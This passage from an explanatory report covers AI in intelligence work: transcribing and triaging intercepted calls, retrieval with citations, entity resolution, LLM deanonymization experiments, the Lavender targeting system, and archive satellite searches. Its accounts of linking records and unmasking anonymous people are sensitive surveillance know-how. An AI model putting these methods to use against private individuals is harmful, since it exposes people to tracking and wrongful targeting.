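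Newer models have made Sayedoff's complaint out of date, at least for transcription. In the October 2026 test, Microsoft's general service matched Sada-ASR on Syrian and beat it on Lebanese, even though more than 100 people had transcribed audio for Sada-ASR's training. OpenAI's system in *Almieyar* got about two-thirds of the words right across the Levantine dialects, including Palestinian. Specialized training still gave clearly better results on Omani and Egyptian, and in many African languages. An agency starting today would probably do better to adapt an existing open-weight model with its own recordings than to build one from scratch.

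### Slang, code words and irony

How well a model handles slang depends partly on its training examples. People's expressions change within a few years, so a model trained on how teenagers in Nablus talk now may misinterpret a call from 2012. The best training data for that call would be other calls from 2012. The Jerusalem Post reported that Unit 8200 also trained its model to recognize the military terms that armed groups use.

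If an organization uses a code word for years, a model can work out its meaning from the many conversations in which it appears. The model has much less evidence if two people agreed on the word last week. A perfect transcript of the message of September 10, 2001, "The match is about to begin", would not reveal whether the speakers meant football. A capable model might find that neither man had ever mentioned the sport and that nobody was playing that day, which would justify investigating further but would not be enough to conclude that the message was in code.

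Code words can be easier to interpret in old recordings, because analysts may have since learned what they meant. If a courier confesses in 2026 that "wedding" meant a delivery of weapons, a model can use that meaning to reinterpret the transcripts of all the courier's calls. It should not apply the same meaning to other people's calls, since families planning real weddings also talk about dates, money, drivers and guests from abroad.

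Irony is harder, because the evidence is often in the voice. "Wonderful, another checkpoint" and "I'll kill him" can mean the opposite of how they read on the page. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that the army used its smaller models to find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a desire to attack Israelis. A model working from transcripts could easily mistake an exasperated joke for a desire to attack. Models that process the audio might do better, but a linguist who knows the dialect and has heard the speaker's other calls is still the safer judge. The linguist would need the original recording, so an agency that kept only transcripts to save space would lose its best way to tell a joke from a threat.

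## Finding the few messages that matter

After software has transcribed and translated a store of phone calls, many of them about groceries, school runs and sick relatives, an agency still has to pick out the few that deserve an analyst's time, a task called triage. The NSA's David Imbordino, quoted by Defense One, said the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more". The most capable models cost too much to run over everything, so a practical system would use cheap methods to discard most of the material and a strong model to read the rest.

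### From a keyword to a cited answer

The step that takes the least computing is a search for exact matches to a selector or keyword. Good keyword software also ranks what it finds. The usual formula, BM25, scores a transcript higher for containing a rare search word than a common one, raises the score when a search word is repeated, and adjusts for the transcript's length. But keyword software still misses calls in which the speakers use euphemisms or a name is transcribed wrongly.

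Searching by meaning can find some calls that don't contain the analyst's search terms. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the analyst's query in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. A query about bribing customs officers might then find a call in which someone says, "the man at the port wants something for his trouble".

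A classifier is a small model that scores every item on one fixed question, such as whether a call concerns weapons purchases. Mark Segal, head of the NSA's research directorate at the time, described the method in GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*. A trained person marks the important documents in a sample, and a model learns from those choices to sort a much larger pile faster than any person could.

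A strong model then reads the remaining messages. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for ordinary documents that shows how this stage can work. The system cuts documents into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens and uses embeddings to pick 300 candidates for each query. A second program compares the query with those candidates token by token and passes a short snippet from each of the best ten to a language model, which decides whether to search again, look at more of a document, or answer. Each snippet keeps its document's identifier so the model can cite the document.

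Suppose an analyst asks how a sanctioned factory obtained a particular valve. The model finds a call in which the factory's buyer thanks someone for "your cousin's help in Dubai". It searches for the cousin and finds a second call, about a delayed shipment, then searches for the shipping company and finds a third. It reports a likely route and lists the three calls, with the time of each relevant remark, so that a linguist can listen to the recordings.

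### What a frontier model adds

A keyword search checks each call separately, but people who know each other leave a lot unsaid. If one man asks whether "the old man got his medicine" and another replies three days later that inspectors have been to the pharmacy, neither call looks suspicious. A model with two years of both men's calls might detect that "medicine" always comes up just before a payment. Ori Goshen of AI21 Labs told +972 Magazine that the main benefit for intelligence agencies is this ability to combine scattered information. He said an officer could ask a chatbot whether two people had ever met, instead of using "primitive search tools".

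A frontier model also makes it easier to ask new questions about old material. A keyword search requires the analyst to guess the right word, and a classifier needs labeled examples, but a frontier model can work from a question such as "Which of these officials complained about debts?" The analyst can also ask what a group stopped discussing after one of its members was arrested, which a list of keywords could not capture.

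The early filtering stages limit this flexibility, however. If a filter set to find calls about weapons discards the calls about debts, the frontier model never reads them. An agency with a new question has to rerun the whole search.

### Recall, precision and rare events

Recall and precision measure how well a search works. Recall is the share of relevant items that the search finds, and precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. A search that flags everything has perfect recall but very low precision.

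When relevant items are rare, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. If 1,000 calls matter in a store of 100 million, a filter with 90 percent recall will flag 900 of them. If it also flags 1 percent of the irrelevant calls, it adds about 1 million false alarms, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged calls matters. A linguist working full time would need about 42 years to check them all at five minutes a call.

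A second reading by a stronger model can make the list manageable. If the model keeps 90 percent of the relevant calls and 0.1 percent of the false alarms, 810 relevant calls remain along with about 1,000 irrelevant ones. Precision rises to 45 percent, and a linguist could check the whole list in about four weeks. Together the two stages miss 190 relevant calls, 100 at the first and 90 at the second.

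Starting from a suspect makes relevant calls much easier to find. Suppose the agency searches only the 10,000 calls made by one suspect's contacts, and 100 of those are relevant. The first filter alone would flag 90 relevant calls and 99 irrelevant ones, about the same precision as two stages achieved on the full store. A tip, a confession or a name from another source can therefore improve the search more than a better model would.

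The relevant calls that the system misses are also hard to count. The first filter leaves 100 relevant calls among the 99 million it discards, so an agency would have to read about a million discarded calls at random to find one. It could instead plant calls it already knows are important among the stored ones and count how many the system finds. But someone has already found those calls, and the ones nobody has found may be harder to find.

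### When both stages make the same mistake

The calculation above assumes that the second model wrongly keeps only 0.1 percent of the calls that fooled the first. That rate may be realistic for ordinary calls, but the second model doesn't get ordinary calls. It gets the million that sounded most like the real thing, such as teenagers planning a raid in a computer game. If the same features mislead both models, the results become much worse:

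| Share of false alarms that the second reading keeps | Irrelevant calls left | Precision | Hours to check the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 | 45 percent | 150 |
| 1 percent | 10,000 | 7.5 percent | 900 |
| 10 percent | 100,000 | 0.8 percent | 8,400 |

Shared mistakes do less harm to recall. If both models would miss the same 100 hard calls, the first discards them and the second may correctly keep all 900 that remain. But an agency that used the second model to check the discarded calls would find none of them and might wrongly conclude that the first model had missed nothing.

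Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or were more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5 percent. But on 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

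*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of three developers' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Exams and forecasts differ from triage, so these figures cannot show which row of the table is realistic, but they do suggest that a second chatbot's opinion is a weak check on the first. An agency would probably do better to combine methods that work differently, such as a keyword search, a record of who called whom, and a linguist who listens to the audio.

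### Evidence from legal document review

Lawyers do the closest public equivalent of triage before a trial, when they search a company's files for everything relevant to the case. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed a law firm's test on 45,004 documents from the American opioid litigation. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's judgments, a language-model tool had 87.7 percent recall and 28.6 percent precision. An older process, in which software ranked documents and junior lawyers reviewed them, had 64.4 percent recall and 39.2 percent precision.

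Cormack and Grossman showed that the law firm's main comparison, which favored the language model, was unfair because the junior lawyers had removed documents from the older software's list but not from the language model's. With the lawyers' judgments applied to both lists, recall was 64 percent for the older software and 59.5 percent for the language model. Without those judgments, recall was 97.2 percent for the older software and 88 percent for the language model, but the older software reached that figure by selecting about three-quarters of the collection.

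Cormack and Grossman also tested a simple classifier they had developed. It learned from the junior lawyers' decisions on 2,000 documents and roughly matched the language model. Preparation took less than an hour, and training and running it took eight seconds on ordinary hardware. It also let the user choose how much precision to give up for more recall, while the language-model tool offered only two usable settings. This supports using simple, fast classifiers for the early stages, at least when the question is fixed and people have time to label examples.

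The language model's low precision would be a serious problem for an intelligence agency. Based on its scores, the tool found 64 relevant documents in the expert's sample and wrongly flagged about 160 of the 927 irrelevant ones, a false-alarm rate of 17 percent. At that rate, it would flag 17 million calls in the example of 100 million. However, the irrelevant documents came from the same industry as the relevant ones, so they were probably harder to rule out than a call about groceries.

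Better results are possible even when relevant items are scarcer. Cormack and Grossman cite tests from 2009 on 569,034 emails, of which 0.3 to 1.5 percent were relevant to each request. The lowest precision was 67.3 percent, with 86.5 percent recall, and the highest was 88.4 percent, with 69.2 percent recall. Those scores imply false-alarm rates below 0.7 percent, better than the 1 percent assumed in the example. But relevant emails were typically still about 600 times as common as one call in 100,000.

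The legal test also shows how much people disagree about what is relevant. The junior lawyers rejected 34 percent of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61 percent of those the lawyers had accepted. Of all the documents either side considered relevant, they agreed on only 32 percent. Retired analysts in an earlier study agreed on a similar 30 to 35 percent. Even one archivist who judged the same records twice agreed with himself on only 60 to 81 percent. An agency's "1,000 calls that matter" would depend heavily on who judged them, and so would any recall figure it reported.

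### Searching hundreds of millions of documents

Researchers have recently begun to test how well language models answer questions by searching large fixed collections. An early test, *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), found that better search software made answers more accurate and reduced the number of searches needed. Vuong and colleagues later used its 830 questions and 100,000 web documents to test their own system. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the system answered 94.9 percent of the questions correctly. On a collection of 553 million documents, it answered 68.4 percent correctly, but that test had only 57 questions, too few to measure precisely how the size of a collection affects accuracy.

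They also measured how much each stage contributed, using a smaller model on the 100,000 documents. The model answered 4.6 percent of the questions without searching and 62.6 percent with embedding search alone. Reranking the passages and cutting them down to snippets raised the share to 70.8 percent. Letting the model reopen documents it had already found, and not showing it the same snippet twice, raised the share to 80.1 percent.

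Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, isolated the effect of size. They asked the same 500 questions about a fictional company's emails, chats, meeting transcripts and other records while adding more and more irrelevant documents. These are the scores out of 100 for correct and complete answers:

| Method | 1,144 documents | 21,614 documents | 511,959 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
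| Keyword ranking (BM25) | 74.7 | 64.9 | 50.5 |
| Embedding search | 58.1 | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| A model browsing the files itself | 77.4 | 62.6 | 30.7 |

The browsing model did best in the smallest collection, but it used 39 times as many tokens per question as keyword ranking, and its performance fell steadily as the collection grew. At full size, it used up its 80 allowed steps on 31 percent of questions. Wang and colleagues concluded that such agents work best after a ranked search has narrowed the collection. They used a modest open-weight model and a very small embedding model, so the best available systems would probably score higher. That decline is still a warning for anyone searching a much larger store, where a few useful calls sit among hundreds of millions of others.

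Newer models do better. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 423 questions over the same 553 million documents, searching only by keyword ranking. It answered 85 to 95 percent correctly, depending on the type of question. On the hardest set it scored 85 percent, while two much smaller open-weight models scored 27.5 and 16.3 percent. When the researchers gave Sol the relevant documents for the 34 questions it had missed, it answered 32 of them, so most of its errors probably came from failing to find the evidence.

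Some of that success came from the model's training. Without searching, Sol answered 52.5 percent of the hardest set and 89.7 percent of the easiest. It would not have this advantage with private phone calls, because its training data could not have covered them.

Sol also found only 11 to 17 percent of the relevant documents. That matters little for a question such as who supplied a valve, because one good document can answer it and many others repeat the same facts. It matters much more if an agency wants to identify everyone who helped the factory, since each name may appear in only one call. The collection was also clean written English, and it contained an answer to every question, whereas analysts often search for things that are not there.

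Giving a model more to read at once can make it miss more of the important facts. *Gavel* (2026) had models summarize legal case files and checked the summaries against lists of important facts. As the files grew from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, the share of those facts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro included fell from 64 to 48 percent, though its precision rose slightly. The models generally left out more than they got wrong. Newer models may do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025, but omissions are a particular danger in triage because an analyst reading a fluent summary cannot see what is missing.

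### Can a model meet the sourcing standards?

American intelligence reports must show where their claims come from. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) known as ICD 203, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate information from their own judgments. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, requires numbered citations that let a reader find each source.

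The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, argued in Just Security that it is "hard to see how an LLM can meet these standards". Its main reason was that a language model generates text from patterns in its training data rather than from particular documents. The model may also give materially different answers to the same question. The Center acknowledged that a system could retrieve and cite documents, but said the effectiveness of this approach in intelligence work was "unproven".

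The objection is convincing for a chatbot that answers from memory, but it is much weaker for a system like the one in the valve example, which retrieves each call before the model reads it and can record which calls it used. ICD 206 counts a single passage or data record as a source, so a recording with a reference number and a time would qualify. Even if the model gives a different answer tomorrow, an analyst can still check today's answer against the calls it cited.

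However, a citation can be real and still not support the claim. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 evaluation in which systems wrote English reports from 4 million news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. People who knew the languages compared the sentences with the documents they cited, and a sentence counted as supported only if every document it cited fully supported it. They also checked the sentences for facts that a good report should contain, and only 39 percent of the 24,399 sentences mentioned any.

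Automating the citation check would save a lot of work, but it introduces errors. Because of a mistake in assigning the work, people judged only 17,071 of the 25,032 sentence-document pairs, and the organizers had a language model judge the rest. On a sample that people had also judged, the model's precision and recall were both about 81 percent. The organizers thought this was similar to the agreement they found when they checked some of the human judgments. An analyst would still need to read the original before an arrest or a diplomatic accusation.

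Other requirements are harder for a model to meet. A transcript can prove that a man said he had bought a valve, but not that he was telling the truth. ICD 203 ties the word "likely" to a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and a model can use the word correctly without a good basis for the number. No citation can support a claim such as "nobody else discussed the shipment", because that depends on how many calls the search missed.

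ICD 206 also applies only to designated products that an agency sends to outside readers, so a list of leads that a model gives to an analyst in the same agency does not have to meet it. According to Pangea Research, a later standard covers how analysts should document their use of AI tools, but it concerns open-source intelligence rather than intercepts. An unsupported guess could therefore influence whom an agency investigates without appearing in a report that cites its sources.

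Analysts may also trust the software too much. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes research on automation bias, in which people check a computer's output less carefully and may keep relying on it even when other evidence contradicts it. A confidently worded summary with ten citations could make this worse if nobody opens the sources. An agency could measure this overreliance by adding known errors to the summaries and counting how many its analysts catch.

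### Predictions about people

A linguist can replay a recording to check what a man said, but can't check whether he is dangerous that way. If a model predicts an attack that he never carries out, the model may have been wrong, or something may have stopped him. The Brennan Center's essay points out that if he attacks without having been flagged, it is equally unclear whether the model missed a sign or there was none.

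Acting on a prediction can make it impossible to check. A source told +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used language models to predict which Palestinians might throw stones at soldiers during raids. If soldiers arrest someone beforehand, nobody can find out whether that person would have thrown a stone. Counting such arrests as correct predictions would make almost any model look accurate.

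The best-known case of software scoring people is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for similar ones in everyone else, but it is not a language model that reads conversations. A 2021 book by Unit 8200's Yossi Sariel suggested features for such a scoring system, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

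Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender uses positive-unlabeled learning, or at least shares its technology with a tool that does. Such software learns from confirmed examples of one group, in this case militants, and from a large population whose status is unknown. It has no confirmed examples of innocent people, so it may treat an innocent habit as suspicious because many known militants share it.

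About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They concluded it was right about Hamas affiliation 90 percent of the time, and the army then approved its sweeping use. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. If the 10 percent error rate held for all of them, about 3,700 were not militants even by the army's own definition.

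That 10 percent is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, so it describes precision and doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed. The false-alarm rate is lower, because 3,700 mistakes among some 2.3 million residents is less than 0.2 percent. That rate would be excellent for a filter whose results a person then examined, but being marked by Lavender could lead to an airstrike on a family home.

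The error rate probably changed as well. When officers ran short of targets, they lowered the score needed for an attack, and the software began to pick out police and civil defense workers. One source said the training data had included such workers. The software also mistakenly picked out militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who had been given a militant's old phone. Checking a sample at one threshold cannot establish how accurate the system is at a lower one.

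One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm from the voice that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. That check could catch a woman marked by mistake or a phone that a man had given to his wife, but not a man marked because he shared a militant's name or had his brother's phone. The officers said they did not have to look at the underlying intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone.

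The Israeli army rejected this account. It told +972 Magazine that it did not use AI to incriminate people, that such systems were only "auxiliary tools", and that an analyst had to verify each target independently. Outsiders cannot examine the records needed to determine which account is correct.

Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 100 officers about five weeks of ten-hour days. One of the officers defended the shortcut by saying there was no time in a war to investigate every junior militant. An agency searching calls from 2012 would rarely be under that time pressure.

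## Linking records and searching old imagery

Several of Lavender's reported mistakes came from confusing one person with another. Any agency can make the same mistake when it combines different kinds of data about people, a practice analysts call fusion. But fusion can also reveal things that no single record contains, and AI can now link some records that share no name or number.

### Three records and one officer

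Suppose a security service discovers in 2026 that a missile engineer has been selling secrets for years. Its phone records from 2015 show that on three evenings an unregistered phone was close to the engineer's, far from his home and office, but they don't show who was carrying it.

The service also has old hotel bookings. On each of those nights, about 20,000 of the year's million visitors stayed in the city. If people chose their dates at random, only about eight would have stayed on all three. Regular business travelers might raise that to 200, and none of their bookings looks odd.

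A border record from 2009 shows that one of the 200 had entered the country on a diplomatic passport. In 2015 he told the hotel that he sold medical equipment. He is now the obvious suspect for the intelligence officer who met the engineer, but some diplomats go into business, so the service still has to find out whether his company existed. If he had used a false name in 2015, the service would have needed something else, such as his photograph, to connect the two records.

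Fusion software stores such results as a graph, a network in which people, phones and places are points and each record is a line between two of them. An analyst can start from the salesman and follow the lines to other cities he visited, unregistered phones that appeared there, and people those phones were near. A language model can do the same when asked a question in plain English, and can list the records behind its answer.

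A few records are enough to single most people out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which knowing where a person was at four times was enough to distinguish 95 percent of the people in a mobile phone dataset. To put a name to one of these distinctive patterns, someone still has to match it to a record that includes the name.

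### How the number of comparisons grows

To build the graph, software has to determine whether two records concern the same person. The standard method dates from 1969, according to *A Primer on the Data Cleaning Pipeline* (2023). The method calculates how much more likely the similarities between two records would be if they described one person rather than two, then sorts pairs into links, non-links and possible links. A shared passport number is much stronger evidence of a link than a shared first name.

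With *n* records there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten times as many records means about a hundred times as many pairs. *A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution* (Papadakis, Skoutas and colleagues, 2019) reviews the usual remedy, blocking, which compares only records that are likely to match. In the example, the service could compare the phone only with guests who stayed in the same city on the same night.

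Blocking determines whether an agency can afford to use a language model at all. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, paid about $450 per million pairs to have a frontier model judge matches. At that price, comparing everything quickly becomes impossible, while comparing each record with 20 likely candidates remains cheap:

| Records | All possible pairs | Cost of comparing all pairs | Cost with 20 candidates each |
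|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | $225 | $9 |
| 1 million | 500 billion | $225 million | $9,000 |
| 1 billion | 500 quadrillion | $225 trillion | $9 million |

Pavani and colleagues then used the frontier model's answers to train a small model that cost only $12 per million pairs. But no model can link two records that blocking never pairs, and their search by meaning could miss names that differed only by a scanning error, such as "Heuslein" and "Hauslein".

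### How false links spread

Pavani and colleagues use three restaurant records to show how one vague entry can cause a false merger. One record is for Sakura Sushi in Portland, another is for a different Sakura Sushi in Seattle, and the third has only the name. The software links the third record to each of the others because neither conflicts with it. It then merges all three into one restaurant without comparing the Portland and Seattle records.

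An intercept that mentions only "Ahmed from the port" could connect a student to an arms buyer in the same way. If software checks 20 million pairs in a large database and wrongly links one in a thousand, it creates 20,000 false links, and each can add all of a stranger's phones, trips and contacts to a person's record.

In a test with 5 million records, following every chain of links reduced the software's F1 from 0.667 to 0.002. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. Pavani and colleagues restored the original score by directly comparing a few records from each group and keeping the groups separate if any pair conflicted. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes another method, which finds the grouping that keeps as many links within groups and as many non-links between groups as possible.

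Following chains of links is still useful when each link is reliable. On a collection of bibliographic references, it raised the score from 0.321 to 0.885, because many true matches were connected only through a third record. An agency that refused to follow chains would make fewer false accusations but miss more networks.

### Telling two people with the same name apart

Language models are good at judging whether two records refer to the same entity. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested them on pairs of records of people, companies and ships from sanctions lists and similar sources. One pair described two men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The existing rule-based software gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1, even though they had different fathers and national identity numbers.

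Among the pairs that analysts had judged to be different, the rules wrongly matched about 62 percent, a small open-weight model about 13 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o about 4 percent. This somewhat overstates GPT-4o's advantage over the rules, because OpenSanctions had set them to catch every possible match and let people remove the false ones.

The models' remaining errors mostly involved names in different alphabets and trivial discrepancies, such as a birth date off by one day. Both are common in intelligence files.

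A language model isn't always worth the money, though. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) tested one against a simple rule that counted shared words, using 2,194 pairs of product listings. The rule was right 95.2 percent of the time and the model 95.1 percent.

### Identifying people without names or numbers

Older fusion tools mostly linked datasets through shared identifiers, such as a phone number. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* argues that language models can also identify people from what they say and how they say it. Several experiments from 2026 support this.

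Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used the data closest to travel or phone records. They gave AI agents the film ratings of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users, plus a few ratings from one of those users with the dates and scores slightly altered. Given two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right user 79 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a purpose-built matching program. Given eight, the gap nearly disappeared, with both right at least 98 percent of the time. Another model, Claude 4.5, did slightly worse than the program when given two ratings.

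Lermen and colleagues tried to link accounts using ordinary writing. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names and links from the forum accounts. They then searched for each person's forum account among about 89,000. One model summarized what each user had revealed, an embedding search picked the 100 most similar accounts, a second model chose one of them, and a third checked the choice.

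When Lermen and colleagues accepted only the most confident matches, so that 99 percent were right, the system found 45 percent of the people. Embedding search alone found 4 percent, and an older matching method found 0.1 percent. When 90 percent of matches had to be right, the share found fell only from 68 to 55 percent as the number of accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000. They extrapolated that it would still be about 27 percent with 100 million accounts, far more than they tested.

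In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart, and the system matched the two sets for a third of the users at 99 percent precision. An agency might similarly connect a man's calls from 2012 with calls he makes today on a new number, just from what he talks about.

Lermen and colleagues also calculated that a simpler version of their system could find 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That would matter a great deal for a stockpile, where most people match nobody of interest. But that precision requires the system to make only about one wrong guess per million people without a match, an error rate too low to measure with the 5,000 such people they tested.

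People who publicly link their accounts probably also reveal more about themselves than a spy would. The same problem affects tests on interviews with scientists, who describe their publications in unusual detail. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined 125 such interviews, from which Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Twenty-four of them discussed published work, and Li identified that work in six. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

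For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The five best systems, two of them open-weight, each identified 47 to 48 percent of the people by searching the web. Removing names of people, places and organizations offered little protection, since at least one system could still identify 85 percent of a sample of previously identified people. Replacing true details with false ones halved the average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Doing so would help with a bad transcript of a phone call, but it could also lead a model to ignore evidence that it had the wrong person.

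The newest models can sometimes recognize an author without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference and never published. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer from the text alone 55 percent of the time, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 5 percent of the time. Open-weight models matched the leaders when they could search the web, but were far behind when they relied on memory.

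A model's memory helps identify only people whose writing was in its training data. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of fewer than 2 percent of texts by people it had reported as unfamiliar. So a commercial model probably would not recognize a driver or a parts supplier who had never published anything. To identify such people, an agency would have to compare the call with others it has stored. None of these experiments used intercepted speech.

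### How China reportedly found CIA officers

Around 2013, Chinese operatives began identifying undercover CIA officers soon after the officers arrived in African and European countries, sometimes right after they cleared passport control. Three former American officials described this to Zach Dorfman for his 2020 Foreign Policy article, *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*. American officials believed China had probably done this by combining several stolen datasets.

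The most important data came from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps personnel files for the US government. Chinese hackers took data on 21.5 million people, including fingerprints, finances and past addresses, and in some cases details from security clearance investigations. Unnamed former officials also said that China had been building databases of flights and passenger lists since about 2010, and had stolen biometric data from Bangkok's international airport. Together, these records could show that an apparently ordinary traveler had an unusual career or pattern of trips.

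Payroll records can also expose intelligence officers. American officials concluded that Russia had identified some of the CIA officers at the US embassy in Moscow, probably because the CIA paid them differently from real diplomats. Some officials thought China had given Russia the data.

The evidence that the data was stolen is much stronger than the evidence for how China used it. The US government disclosed the OPM breach in 2015. William Evanina, then the top American counterintelligence official, said on the record that China collects bulk personal data to help track people it sees as enemies. But the claims about officers at airports come from Foreign Policy's unnamed sources, and even they were inferring China's method from its results. The CIA declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy did not respond.

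Other explanations were possible. From 2010 to about 2012, China had used a flaw in the CIA's secret communication system to destroy the agency's network of agents there. Writers often link this case to guest records stolen from the Marriott hotel chain, and hotel bookings would fit the pattern well, but Dorfman's article does not mention Marriott.

If the officials were right, China did this about ten years before ChatGPT. Personnel files and passenger lists already contain names, birth dates and document numbers, so older software can link them. Language models should help more with phone calls, letters and reports, which often lack these details.

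### Finding a balloon in old satellite pictures

In early February 2023, a Chinese balloon about 40 meters wide drifted across the United States until a fighter jet shot it down off South Carolina. Corey Jaskolski, who runs the AI company Synthetaic, then looked for it in pictures the satellite company Planet had already taken. Nobody had ever found such a balloon in satellite images, so he had no examples to train a detector on.

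Jaskolski drew a picture of the balloon to search with. Planet's cameras photograph red, green and blue a fraction of a second apart, so a moving balloon should appear as three colored blobs side by side. Planet's *How we tracked the Chinese balloon in satellite data* reports that Synthetaic's software took less than two minutes to find a match over South Carolina. The team checked the match against the balloon's expected size, local sightings and wind maps, then used that image instead of the drawing for later searches.

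They traced the balloon back to where it had entered the continental United States, north of Spokane, Washington, but lost it over Alaska. They could not work out from wind models where it had crossed the Pacific, so they loaded seven days of images covering much of East Asia, about 60 terabytes, and found the balloon again near Taiwan. The earliest of their 12 sightings was from January 15, 16 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan.

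Both companies sell the products they described, and neither said how many false matches people had to reject. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024), by other researchers, analyzes Planet's stored pictures of the balloon and includes one of a Chinese balloon over Colombia, where Synthetaic had reported finding a second balloon.

According to Taiwan News, Synthetaic later repeated the exercise for the BBC, searching the archive for a balloon reported over Taiwan in September 2021.

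In both searches, Synthetaic needed to know roughly where to look. Planet collects about 30 terabytes a day worldwide, so even the large search over Asia covered only as much data as Planet collects in two days. A balloon is also bright, isolated and about ten times as wide as the smallest thing the cameras can distinguish. A truck carrying a missile under trees would be much harder to find, and a picture taken on a cloudy day may show nothing.

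### More pictures than analysts

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery for the US government, has long had more pictures than it can examine, leaving a backlog like the FBI's unheard recordings. Robert Cardillo, who directed the NGA until 2019, told Federal News Network that in his era a picture nobody examined "went into the library", where an analyst might look for it later.

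Cardillo estimated that the agency would need eight million analysts to examine all the commercial satellite imagery it expected over the next 20 years by hand, according to Breaking Defense. In a speech the following year (NGA, *GEOINT 2018 Symposium*, 2018), he joked that it would be roughly 7.999 million short. Federal News Network reported his estimate as six million. Most of the images would have shown nothing of interest, and Cardillo used the number to argue for automation rather than to plan recruitment.

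By 2026 the American military was relying heavily on software for this work. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military had used to analyze data. Maven began as a project to recognize objects in drone video and now combines many kinds of data.

Vance (2026), in *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*, reported in July that the agency was still asking companies for AI that could detect changes on the ground anywhere in the world. It may have secret tools that already do some of this. But spotting every new building or road differs from finding one balloon, because software has to separate real changes from shadows, snow and crops, and someone has to decide which changes matter.

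### What prevents fusion inside governments

Incompatible formats used to be a major obstacle to linking records, but AI has considerably reduced the problem. The OpenSanctions test used records from 293 sources with 131 kinds of field, and language models could compare the records without a special program for each source. Just Security points out that the models can also extract facts directly from transcripts and reports, which analysts once had to sort into categories by hand.

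Missing identifiers are harder to overcome. Half of the records that Smith and colleagues used had five or fewer fields filled in, and only 14 percent listed an alias. A model can use a person's job, relatives or way of speaking instead, but if a record contains only a common name, no model can determine which person it refers to. Pavani and colleagues required more confidence to link two records when they had fewer filled-in fields in common. In a collection of music records, that raised cluster purity, a measure of how free the groups are of wrongly merged records, from 78 to 86 percent. An agency also loses some links because reports mask certain people's names for legal reasons.

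Better models do less to remove secrecy than any other obstacle. Agencies divide their most sensitive files into compartments, each open only to people who need it for their work. If the phone record in the example were in one compartment and the border record in another, perhaps no analyst would be allowed to see both.

Two offices can compare phone numbers without showing each other their files by converting the numbers to codes with a shared secret key and looking for codes that match. This finds only exact matches. To link people by what they say, a model has to read both sets of files, and anyone who can question the model might then learn what is in a compartment they aren't allowed to open.

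Opening every file to one system would also give a foreign intelligence service a single place to steal from. The OPM theft was so damaging partly because one office held the personal histories of millions of people, and a fused database would also contain the links between those people.

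## Encrypted traffic kept for later decryption

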